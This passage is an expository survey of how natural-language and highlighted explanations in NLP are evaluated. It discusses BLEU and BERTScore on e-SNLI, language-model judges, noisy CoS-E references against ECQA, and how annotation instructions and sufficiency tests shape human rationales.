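Newer measures are designed to detect the same meaning in different words. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. "Carrying" can then count as a near match for "holds". BLEURT is trained on human judgments of text.

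BERTScore and BLEURT match human ratings only slightly better than BLEU does. *e-ViL* (2021) compared several measures with human ratings of 3,566 model-written explanations for tasks that involve images. On one of its three datasets, a version of e-SNLI with photographs in place of the premises, the correlation with human ratings was 0.139 for BLEU, 0.189 for BERTScore and 0.208 for BLEURT. Over all three datasets, no measure exceeded 0.293.

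Two correct explanations of the same pair may not mean the same thing. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* The premise is that a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by, and the hypothesis is that he performs a mime act while angry people glare. One model's explanation of the contradiction was "Happy people are not angry people." Another's was that he couldn't play the accordion and perform a mime act at the same time. These explanations share no words and rest on different facts, so even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning should give them a low score.

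The opposite error also occurs. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a model whose explanations included claims with no basis in the image or the hypothesis. Its BERTScore did not reflect these unsupported claims.

Schuff and colleagues tested whether higher scores on e-SNLI corresponded to better ratings from readers. Crowd workers judged explanations from seven models, along with the human references, for 100 sentence pairs. The models differed by up to 10 points in BLEU and widely in BLEURT, but the models furthest apart on either score did not differ significantly in the ratings. The human references ranked in the lower half on all four questions, which covered the label, the explanation, its grammar and its use of common sense. The references did not differ significantly from the models, so their low ranking doesn't show that the models wrote better explanations, but the results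 do suggest that closeness to an e-SNLI reference is a poor goal for a model that already writes well.

Recent language models make the mismatch more visible, because they can explain a sentence pair without having learned e-SNLI's style. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, prompted four of them to explain 840 pairs. The models' explanations had BLEU scores between 2.9 and 5.1, compared with 22.40 for the label-first model of 2018. The test pairs were different, so the exact gap means little, but models that write in their own style can be expected to score lower. All four had BERTScores between 0.872 and 0.885. Their explanations may have been equally good, or BERTScore may not be sensitive enough to show the differences.

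Researchers still report such scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares new explanations with those in e-SNLI using BERTScore and a standardized version of BLEU, and treats similarity as a sign of how plausible users would find the new ones.

### Language models as judges

The other replacement for BLEU is to have a language model rate the quality of explanations, which it can do without a reference explanation. Human judgment is still needed, but people now rate explanations instead of writing references, and researchers check whether the model's ratings agree with theirs.

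*ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's ratings of 300 human-written explanations, 100 of them from e-SNLI, with those of trained research assistants. Both rated how informative and clear the explanations were, and the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.64 to 0.89. ChatGPT was better at coarse distinctions. Its F1 score against the human ratings was 0.88 when it sorted the e-SNLI explanations into low and high informativeness, but 0.64 when there was also a middle category.

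Huang and colleagues first collected ratings from crowd workers but discarded them because the workers agreed so little (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.139). Trained raters reached 0.72. A judge's measured agreement with people therefore depends on who supplies the ratings. Noise among crowd workers might also partly explain why Schuff and colleagues found so few differences between models.

Findings from 2025 and 2026 on how closely language-model judges match human judges are mixed. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) found that language-model judges' scores for answers to statistics problems were closer to human scores than BLEU or BERTScore were. *XAI-Arena* (2026) reviews work on other subjective tasks that reports moderate to strong correlations with human ratings, depending on the judge and the wording of its instructions. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine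 Learning Explanations?* (2025) found significant differences between model and human judges on explanations of a simple flower classifier and concluded that the models weren't ready to replace people.

The most direct test on e-SNLI is less encouraging. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. They asked 48 people to rate how trustworthy and coherent explanations from full and quantized models were. The raters agreed fairly well on the free-text explanations, with an alpha of 0.71. The language-model judges also mostly agreed with each other, but their ratings correlated weakly or negatively with the human ratings, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

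Judges that agree with each other therefore still need to be checked against people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about a single judge that gives the same verdict every time. Wang and colleagues suggest that their judges may have responded to surface features such as fluency and length because the quality differences were subtle. If so, judges may still be able to tell good explanations from bad ones, which would fit ChatGPT's better results on the coarse scale.

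## CoS-E and ECQA: when the reference explanations are poor

Many of the human explanations in CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations) explain nothing. This is more basic than the problem with e-SNLI, where most of the human explanations are correct and the difficulty came mainly from how researchers compared them with machine explanations.

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) added explanations to CommonsenseQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Version 1.0 of the resulting dataset, CoS-E, covers 8,560 questions with three possible answers each, and version 1.11 covers 10,962 questions with five. They wanted to train models to answer more accurately and considered the explanations good enough for that, although many "remain noisy". Other researchers then used them as reference explanations.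 This use demands more of each explanation, because a model can learn from a large collection that includes some useless examples, but comparing an AI explanation with a useless reference doesn't measure its quality.

### How CoS-E collected its explanations

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a question, its possible answers and the correct one. The prompt was "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?", although no model had predicted anything. Each worker highlighted words in the question and wrote a short explanation based on them. Each question got one explanation.

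The web page let workers continue only if they had highlighted at least one word and written an explanation of at least four words that did more than copy part of the question or an answer. Rajani and colleagues later deleted template sentences, such as those stating that an answer was the only correct option, and collected replacements. None of these checks required the explanation to be relevant to the question.

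Wiegreffe and Marasović found the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys", with that spelling, attached to 529 different questions in CoS-E version 1.11. It has four words, so it passes the length check. They suspect a single worker pasted it in. "Health complications" appears 134 times, and variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear 522 times. Together, these three make up almost 11% of the dataset.

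*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives two more examples. When the question is what a girl who disapproved of kissing boys thought that boys had, the answer is "cooties" and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed", apparently copied from a description of a film called *Cooties*. When the question is what you fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer" and the explanation is "health complications", which is too short to have passed the length check that Rajani and colleagues describe.

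Narang and colleagues warn against trusting BLEU scores on CoS-E because its reference explanations are so noisy. Rajani and colleagues' model scored only 4.1 BLEU, which Rajani's team took as a sign that people and models explain things in very different ways. But almost anyone would score low against references this noisy. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Narang's team wrote some new explanations by hand, and those also had a very low BLEU score against the originals.

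### ECQA adds reasons against the wrong answers

Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, collected new explanations for all 10,962 questions and called the resulting dataset ECQA. They first decided that an explanation should contain everything needed to justify the correct answer, a reason against each wrong answer, and nothing redundant. Annotators at a private firm then wrote two lists of simple facts for each question, one supporting the correct answer and one ruling out the others, and combined them into a paragraph. To prevent contradictions, one annotator handled all the questions about a given concept. A separate team at the firm checked quality, and the researchers made random checks.

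ECQA's paragraphs average 49.5 words, compared with 6.8 for CoS-E's explanations. About two thirds of the listed facts concern wrong answers.

One item in both datasets asks for the result of applying for a job. The choices are "anxiety and fear", "increased workload", "praise", "less sleep" and "being employed", and the last is recorded as correct. The CoS-E explanation is "being employed applying for job", which only puts the answer next to words from the question. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) points out the same weakness in CoS-E's explanation for another item, where ECQA adds background knowledge.

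For the job question, ECQA adds the missing step: "Applying for a job is followed by attending interview which results in being employed." It then states, without giving a reason, that applying may not lead to the other options. A good reason would be hard to find, since applying for a job often causes anxiety. Requiring annotators to reject every wrong answer can therefore produce filler, as in another item where ECQA just calls skydiving "an irrelevant answer".

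Three judges compared the two datasets on 100 questions. On average, they judged ECQA better overall in 92.3% of cases and CoS-E better in 0.3%. The comparison's design somewhat favoured ECQA, because the judges used criteria that ECQA's designers had written, and nobody had asked CoS-E's workers to rule out wrong answers. The judges also rated ECQA better at avoiding redundancy in 76% of cases, even though its explanations are about seven times as long. Their overall impression may have influenced that rating.

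### Do people prefer the human explanations?

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared the human explanations in CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI with explanations by a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 solved examples with explanations, followed by a new item and its correct answer for GPT-3 to explain. The researchers supplied the answer because people in pilot studies had rated explanations lower when they disagreed with the answer.

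For each dataset, the researchers had three crowd workers compare the two explanations of each of 250 items. In the first round, the explanations in GPT-3's prompt came from the dataset. In the second, the researchers replaced them with explanations they had carefully written themselves.

| Dataset | Explanations in the prompt | Human preferred | Tie | GPT-3 preferred | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
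| CoS-E | from the dataset | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | from the dataset | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% | 0.2 |
| e-SNLI | from the dataset | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% | 0.3 |
| CoS-E | by the researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | by the researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 0.4 |
| e-SNLI | by the researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% | 0.2 |

GPT-3 beat CoS-E even when it had only CoS-E's explanations to imitate, and even though it sometimes reproduced the sentence about rivers. With better examples, written by researchers who knew what a good explanation looked like, it matched ECQA and came closer to e-SNLI. But most of the explanations it competed against came from crowd workers, so this second comparison isn't simply between people and a machine.

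The alpha values of 0.2 to 0.5 show that judges often disagreed about the same pair. The percentages summarize the votes overall but are a poor guide to which explanation of a particular item is better. For the job question, two of three judges preferred GPT-3's explanation, "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome," to ECQA's. GPT-3's explanation leaves out the interview and adds only that having a job is good.

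This is a typical weakness of GPT-3's explanations. In a separate study, workers rated each explanation on its own. GPT-3's explanations were more grammatical than the human ones but contained less new information. They averaged 0.1 for new information on both tasks, on a scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.6 for ECQA and 0.2 for e-SNLI. They also supported the correct answer less well than ECQA's and e-SNLI's explanations, though better than CoS-E's. All three judges found GPT-3's explanation acceptable for only 46.3% of the common-sense questions and 31.5% of the sentence pairs.

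The overall acceptability of an explanation had almost no correlation with whether it added new information (0.05), and a higher correlation with grammar (0.31). So people can approve of a fluent explanation that adds little, which limits what we can learn about quality from a preference study.

These results are too old to show what current language models can do, and some newer studies leave out human explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, from November 2026, 12 people ranked 120 machine-written explanations, three for each of 40 factual claims. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 do compare human explanations with those of newer models, by measuring how much each kind helps a model do a task.

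### Grading an explanation by how much it helps a model

Yao and colleagues had proposed this approach in 2023 as a way to grade human explanations without treating them as a gold standard. They trained one model on the questions alone and another on the questions with their explanations. Their score, called Treu, combines three accuracies:

Treu = (A_with,with − A_without,without) + (A_without,with − A_without,without)

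The first subscript indicates whether the model had explanations in training, and the second whether it had them in testing. The first bracket is the gain from having explanations in both training and testing, and the second is the gain from having them only in testing. Researchers already used the second bracket alone, as the simulatability score. Treu can range from −2 to 2.

For the T5 model on ECQA, the calculation is (0.989 − 0.572) + (0.746 − 0.572) = 0.591. The table also includes ComVE, where the task is to pick the sentence that goes against common sense. The last column gives the score for a second model, BART.

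| Dataset | T5: no explanations | T5: in testing only | T5: in training and testing | Treu, T5 | Treu, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.989 | 0.591 | 0.483 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.803 | 0.197 | 0.263 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 0.695 | 0.645 | 0.878 | 0.133 | 0.252 |
| e-SNLI | 0.907 | 0.676 | 0.981 | −0.157 | −0.140 |
| ComVE | 0.880 | 0.527 | 0.949 | −0.284 | −0.164 |

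Treu ranks the datasets in the same order with T5 and BART, whereas the simulatability score puts e-SNLI ahead of ComVE with T5 and behind it with BART. Yao and colleagues count this consistency in Treu's favour, though two models is a small sample. Treu also scores ECQA above CoS-E, which matches the human judges' view. CoS-E still gets a positive score, so explanations that people consider poor can help a model.

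The result that CoS-E's explanations are better than e-SNLI's is harder to believe, and the formula itself may be responsible for it. T5 already got 90.7% of e-SNLI right without explanations, so it could gain at most 9.3 points in the first bracket. It gained 7.4, about 80% of the maximum. With CoS-E v1.11, it gained about 50% of the maximum, but that was 19.5 points because it started from a much lower accuracy.

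The second bracket also lowers e-SNLI's score because a model that hadn't been trained to use explanations did much worse when it received them. The drop was largest for neutral pairs, and Yao and colleagues suspect that the negations in those explanations confused the model. After training, the model used the explanations well, so the drop partly reflects the lack of training. Yao and colleagues warn that people may not judge explanations with a higher Treu score to be better.

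In 2025, Dhaini and colleagues made a similar comparison that included machine explanations. They trained four small language models to classify e-SNLI pairs and health claims, with and without explanations. On e-SNLI, human explanations raised average accuracy by about 29 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's explanations raised it by 17 to 19. On the health claims, machine explanations helped more than human ones.

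### Does a helpful explanation just leak the answer?

The people who wrote these explanations knew the correct answer, and 58% of the explanations in CoS-E v1.0 contain it. A model that receives "being employed applying for job" along with the five choices can find the correct one by matching words. ECQA's paragraphs explain why one choice is right and the others are wrong, so a model that receives them may need little common sense to reach 98.9% accuracy.

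Rajani and colleagues' results support this objection. Their model got 63.8% of questions right without explanations and 89.8% with them. It still got 84.5% when given only the explanation and the answer choices, without the question. Yao and colleagues found that models trained with explanations did worse than ordinary models when tested without them. They concluded that such models learn to rely on the explanations rather than gain new knowledge from them.

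Leakage could also explain part of the human advantage on e-SNLI. Dhaini and colleagues told the language models not to reveal or hint at the label, but the people who wrote e-SNLI's explanations had no such instruction. Their wording usually reveals the label.

One reply is that a good explanation should make the answer easier to infer. If you learn that applications lead to interviews and interviews lead to jobs, you can guess the answer because you now have a reason for it. If you removed everything that pointed to the answer, the explanation would no longer explain it. The objection therefore applies only to help that simply stating the answer would also have given.

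Rajani and colleagues tried to separate the two by using only explanations that shared no word with any of the choices. Accuracy was 67.6%, an improvement of about 4 points instead of 26. Only 23% of the explanations qualified, so the smaller amount of training data may account for some of the difference. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a version of the simulatability score that adjusts for leakage.

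A cleaner test is to withhold the explanations for the questions the model has to answer. When Rajani and colleagues used CoS-E explanations only in training, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.5%, and from 56.7% to 58.2% on version 1.11. These explanations seem to teach a model something, but far less than the 26-point gain suggested.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) avoids the problem in a similar way. The explanations appear only in the solved examples in a model's prompt, so they can't give away the answer to a new question. In tests with four models and six benchmarks, adding explanations often improved accuracy on classification tasks. On datasets with human explanations, such as ECQA and e-SNLI, explanations written by a separate language model were competitive with the human ones. Performance also partly held up when the researchers swapped explanations between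 examples, so some of the benefit may come from having explanations in the prompt at all, whether or not they fit the question.

### Getting better explanations from people

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend having a second person check each explanation. In the simpler version, other workers rate the explanations and researchers discard the worst. Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer to have the second person edit the explanation. An editor would notice that "health complications" doesn't belong under a question about printers, and editing also makes the dataset less dependent on one writer's habits. Some of the evidence comes from related tasks. When workers edited hypotheses for NLI instead of writing new ones, part of the dataset contained fewer accidental clues to the label.

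Researchers can keep the rejected explanations as examples of what a model should avoid, as *COPA-SSE* (2022) did with its weaker ones. *COPA-SSE* collected up to nine explanations per question from different workers, who chose a relation from a list and filled in the two things it connects.

Training annotators can prevent some bad explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe how workers on VCR, a dataset of questions about images, had to pass an exam and were given examples of good explanations. The lead researcher reviewed work every 48 hours and sent feedback. A small group of reliable workers also rated about one task in 50, and the team removed annotators with low ratings. But even trained annotators may be unable to explain some judgments well, such as whether someone is lying.

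Wiegreffe and colleagues had people judge explanations instead of writing them. GPT-3 wrote five explanations per item, and three workers decided whether each was acceptable. At least one of the five was acceptable to all three workers for 79.5% of the common-sense questions and 51.2% of the sentence pairs. The researchers then trained a smaller model on such judgments to pick the best explanation. Judges preferred the GPT-3 explanations it picked to those in CoS-E in 93.5% of votes and to those in ECQA in 70.1%, though their agreement on ECQA was close to chance (an alpha of 0.05). Against e-SNLI, the GPT-3 explanations received 43.2% of the votes and the human explanations 49.9%.

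Judging explanations is faster than writing them, and researchers can easily combine several yes-or-no votes. However, the votes partly reflect superficial qualities. A version of the selection model given only the explanations picked one that all three judges accepted for 47.3% of the common-sense questions, compared with 30.6% for random choice and 59.9% for the version also given the question and answer.

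## Movie reviews and other highlighted texts: how instructions shape the reference

Competent annotators can also produce a poor reference if researchers later use their answers for a question they weren't asked. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) collected the best-known film-review highlights to train a classifier on fewer labelled reviews. For each highlighted passage, they made a copy of the review without it and trained the classifier to be less sure about the copy. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

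Incomplete highlights were good enough for this. The guidelines asked for the "most important words and phrases" that would tell someone to see the film or not to see it. Annotators didn't need to mark everything and could skim plot summaries. One of the researchers, working alone, marked 1,800 of the 2,000 reviews, averaging 8.55 passages per review.

These guidelines let the annotator decide how much is enough. In a separate comparison, two paid students worked from the same instructions, but one marked 5.02 passages per review and the other 10.14. About 70% of the first student's passages overlapped with something the second had marked, but only 42% of the second student's overlapped with something the first had marked.

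### ERASER and its two ways of matching

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned these highlights into reference explanations. The benchmark puts seven datasets with human highlights into one format, so that researchers can score any model's highlights against them.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | Share highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | what a clinical trial found | 4,761 | 1.3% |
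| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a Wikipedia text | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | positive or negative | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | whether an answer about a text is true | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | common-sense questions | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | natural language inference | 16 | 27.3% |

The shares above are for the training data. DeYoung and colleagues knew that the film highlights were incomplete, so they hired two fluent English speakers to mark all the evidence in the 200 test reviews. In a sample of 50 exhaustively highlighted reviews, the highlights covered 19.1% of the text. There were more passages than in the original highlights (about 12 per review), and they were longer (12.8 words instead of about 7). The reviews and annotators also differed, so the instruction may not explain the whole increase.

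The change lowers the scores of models that learn from the original highlights. Suppose a model copies the style of those highlights perfectly and marks 9.4% of a review, all of it within the 19.1% that an exhaustive annotator marked. Its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.49 and its F1 is 0.66. It loses a third of the possible F1 because the annotators for training and testing followed different instructions.

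DeYoung and colleagues considered exact matching too harsh, since one extra word prevents a match but usually leaves the meaning intact. They instead count a machine passage as a match if its intersection over union with some human passage is above 0.5, and calculate F1 from these matches. They also report an ordinary F1 over single words. On the film reviews, the two scores disagreed for a model in which one network selects words and another classifies the review from those words alone. Training the selector on human highlights raised its passage score from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered its word score from 0.322 to 0.285. Without that training, the selector probably picked scattered words, which can raise the word score but rarely cover half of a passage.

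The benchmark's figures for human agreement also need some care. For the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compare each of two annotators with the majority vote of both, and report an average F1 of 0.80, with precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.99. If a majority of two means that both marked the word, recall is high almost by definition, because each annotator has marked all the majority's words. In that case, the F1 between the two annotators can't be higher than about 0.69, so a machine explanation with an F1 of 0.69 would match a person as well as another person does.

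Both kinds of matching treat all marked words as equally important. In *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, Sen, Samory and colleagues give the example "He's not too bad", where an annotator justifies the label "positive" by marking "not", "too" and "bad". One machine explanation marks "not" and "bad", and another marks "too" and "bad". Each has two of the three words, so both have an intersection over union of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80. But the second leaves out the negation, and "too bad" suggests the opposite label.

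Two annotators' highlights can overlap even when they disagree about the label. In the study by Zaidan and colleagues, one annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive. Another called the review negative and marked part of the same sentence as support.

### Two questions about one review

Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, collected the questions that researchers had put to annotators and found that they differed widely even for sentiment. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film. Cansu Sen and colleagues (2020; not the Sen cited above) asked for "ALL words that reflect this sentiment". Their annotators were therefore asked to mark every word that conveyed a feeling, rather than only the best evidence for a recommendation.

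Another invented review reads: "A dull, lifeless thriller with a dreadful score. Save your money." Someone who answers the first question might mark "dull, lifeless thriller" and "Save your money". The last three words express no feeling, but they are the clearest advice in the review. (Zaidan and colleagues gave their annotators "don't go see this movie" as one example.) Someone who answers the second question would probably mark "dull", "lifeless" and "dreadful". The two references share only two words, which gives an F1 of 0.44.

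| Machine explanation | F1 against the advice reference | F1 against the sentiment reference |
|---|---|---|
| "dull", "lifeless", "dreadful" | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| "Save your money" | 0.67 | 0 |

Each machine explanation wins against one reference and loses against the other, although neither annotator made a mistake.

### Seven ways to ask

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested the effect of instruction wording in a controlled experiment. They chose 100 film-review sentences from SST-2 and 100 questions from CoS-E, all with clear labels. Three workers on Mechanical Turk marked each item after seeing the correct label.

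Chiang and Lee first varied who could take part. Mechanical Turk reports the share of a worker's past tasks that clients approved. When they admitted workers with approval rates above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations contained no marks, although they had warned workers in the instructions that they would reject empty work. With approval rates above 95%, the figure was about 1.7%. But some of these workers, and some with the platform's "master" qualification, still marked only the first word of a text or picked words apparently at random. For the rest of the study, Chiang and Lee chose workers by hand after a trial of ten similar tasks.

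Each of these workers then received one of seven requests. Four were vague, using either "word" or "part" and either "support" the label or "critical for predicting" it. Two added sample highlights, either short or long, to a vague request. The last told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the label.

Chiang and Lee scored five explanation methods against each set of highlights using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and counted only the best match among the three annotators. The table shows three of the methods on the film sentences. Gradient measures how much the output changes when a word's numerical representation changes slightly. Integrated Gradient adds up these effects as the representation goes from blank to its full value. Occlusion hides each word and records how the output changes.

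| Request | Words marked: film | Words marked: CoS-E | Gradient | Integrated Gradient | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 36% | 32% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Words critical for predicting | 29% | 43% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Parts that support | 32% | 30% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Parts critical for predicting | 38% | 36% | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Short sample highlights | 36% | 33% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
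| Long sample highlights | 45% | 38% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The choice between "word" and "part" had no consistent effect. People marked more text after seeing long sample highlights than after seeing short ones, and the removal test produced the shortest highlights on both datasets. On the film sentences, the removal test also produced the best agreement between annotators, while sample highlights did not improve agreement. On CoS-E, people agreed fairly well under most instructions, perhaps because the questions are short and common sense varies less than taste in films.

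Integrated Gradient clearly outscored Gradient under the removal test but scored clearly lower with long samples, so a researcher could reverse their ranking by changing one sentence of the instructions. Gradient, Integrated Gradient and a third gradient-based method still scored above Occlusion and LIME under every set of instructions. With 100 sentences and one model, differences of a few hundredths may be noise, but Integrated Gradient's score varied by 0.13 across instructions, which is more than most of the gaps between methods.

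The removal test is attractive because it gives annotators a definition of importance. However, it also resembles how some explanation methods work, particularly Occlusion. Chiang and Lee expected Occlusion to do best with it, and it did, by a small margin. Choosing the most precise instruction may therefore also favor some methods over others.

### Two tests that use the model

So far, people's marks have been the standard. ERASER also includes two tests of whether a highlight matters to the model, and researchers can apply them to human highlights too. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the label it chose after reading the whole text. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, define the tests as

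Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(whole text) − p(highlight alone))

Comprehensiveness = max(0, p(whole text) − p(text without the highlight))

A highlight is sufficient if the model is about as confident from the highlight alone. It is comprehensive if the model loses its confidence when the highlight is missing. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. (ERASER reports the plain differences, so a low sufficiency is good there.)

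Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate the distinction with a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and says the reviewer won't waste any more words on it. Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.98 for the whole review. This probability and those below are invented.

| Highlight | p, highlight alone | p, without the highlight | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
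| "extraordinarily horrendous" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| the same, plus "waste any more words on it" | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| "this film" | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0 |

The first highlight is a good reason for the label. It scores low on comprehensiveness only because the review contains a second reason.

These tests can rank methods differently from human highlights. DeYoung and colleagues compared ways of scoring words for a film-review classifier. They measured agreement with people by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method ranks marked words above unmarked ones. The model's attention weights reached 0.417 and LIME 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for random scores. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention. If the removal test is right, LIME described the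 model more accurately than attention did, even though it agreed less with people.

### Human highlights often fail both tests

Carton and colleagues applied the tests to human highlights from six datasets, with four kinds of model. RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model, was the most accurate on all six, but on five of them the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models. The highlights were more comprehensive for RoBERTa, but the comprehensiveness scores reached only about 0.3 to 0.5.

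Individual highlights scored poorly for different reasons. For the claim that *No Way Out* was released in 1997, the annotator's highlight left out the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005. In a comment with two personal attacks, the annotator marked only one. That highlight had a sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the other attack was enough for the model to make the same prediction. In an e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator marked just those two words, which are the whole contradiction, but sufficiency was 0.002 because the model hadn't learned that they conflict. Carton and colleagues blame the annotators for the first two failures and the test for the third.

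The tests also give the model fragments, which differ from the full texts it was trained on. To see how much this matters, Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the highlights alone. On four of the six datasets, this model was more accurate on highlights than one trained on full texts. So part of the apparent insufficiency arises because the model wasn't trained on fragments, and a low score by itself doesn't show that the human explanation was bad.

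Whether a failure matters depends on how the highlights are used. Wiegreffe and Marasović consider sufficiency necessary, because marked words that don't indicate the label can't justify it. They don't consider comprehensiveness necessary. If a review contains "great" twice, marking one of them is a valid explanation, though the model may have used the other. Comprehensiveness does matter when researchers use human highlights to score machine highlights that have to be complete, because incomplete human highlights can't match them.

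Researchers can't reliably tell from a short description whether existing highlights are complete. DeYoung and colleagues treat FEVER's highlights as complete, but Carton and colleagues don't. Both groups treat e-SNLI's highlights as complete, but Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree because of the dataset's rule for neutral pairs.

### When there is nothing to mark

That rule allowed e-SNLI's workers to mark words only in the hypothesis. For example, the premise of one neutral pair is "A shirtless man wearing white shorts", and the hypothesis is that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The marked words concern the running, but a reader who sees only those words can't tell whether the premise confirms the running, rules it out or leaves it open. Marking a few more words wouldn't help much, because a reader has to see the whole premise to know that it doesn't mention running. A sufficient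 highlight would have to include nearly all the text, so it would no longer single out a reason.

The rule also makes the retraining result, which was strongest for e-SNLI, harder to interpret. If only neutral pairs have no marks in the premise, a model trained on highlights can recognize "neutral" from the missing premise without understanding the words that remain.

Comments without a personal attack are a more extreme case. Carton and colleagues used a dataset from a study in which students highlighted the attacks in Wikipedia comments. The students marked about 35% of the words in comments labelled as attacks and less than 5% in the others, where there is usually nothing to highlight. When the reference is empty, a machine explanation that marks even one word has no overlap with it.

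The sufficiency test errs in the opposite direction and gives high scores to these empty highlights. For example, the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." has nothing highlighted, but its sufficiency is 0.971. The model predicts "no attack" even when it receives no text, so an empty highlight leads to nearly the same prediction as the full comment.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much better a highlight does than an empty one:

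Normalized sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

S is the highlight's sufficiency and S₀ is that of an empty highlight. For the comment above, both are 0.971, so the corrected score is 0. The correction also helps with the film example. If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.50 when it sees no text, S₀ is 0.52, and the score for "this film" falls from 0.54 to 0.04, while "extraordinarily horrendous" scores 0.94. They divide comprehensiveness by 1 − S₀ for the same reason. After these corrections, highlights for comments without attacks were barely more informative than empty ones.

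A better model or a more careful annotator wouldn't solve this problem, so Wiegreffe and Marasović advise researchers to check whether highlighting can explain a label before they collect highlights for it. These two labels are easy to explain with a sentence, such as "The premise doesn't say what the man is doing."

### Can people check a machine's draft?

ERASER's hired readers took about five minutes per film review to mark every piece of evidence, and medical professionals took 31 minutes per clinical-trial article. In a newer approach, a language model drafts the highlights and people check them.

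In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) did this for SST-2 and for CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Mihaila wrote seven versions of the instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested them against human highlights and used the best to draft several thousand training examples. For the test examples, the paper reports that Krippendorff's alpha between two people was 0.84 for sentiment and 0.64 for grammaticality. By comparison, alpha was 0.46 for the three annotators of HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset whose highlights came from people.

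The two people's task is less clear. Mihaila writes in the main text that they annotated the test sets independently, but the appendix says they verified highlights that the model had generated, for 195 sentiment examples and 51 grammar examples. If the appendix is right, their agreement doesn't mean the same as HateXplain's, because two people who check the same draft without consulting each other can both be influenced by it.

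The first film review in this reference shows how much a shared draft could raise agreement. Working alone, annotator A marked "Painfully slow, clumsy" and annotator B marked "slow, clumsy dialogue", for an alpha of 0.55. Suppose both had instead received a draft that marked "Painfully slow, clumsy", and A accepted it while B added "dialogue" but left "Painfully" because it seemed harmless. They would then disagree on one word instead of two, and alpha would rise to 0.79, although neither had changed their mind about the review. Alpha corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement caused by a shared draft.

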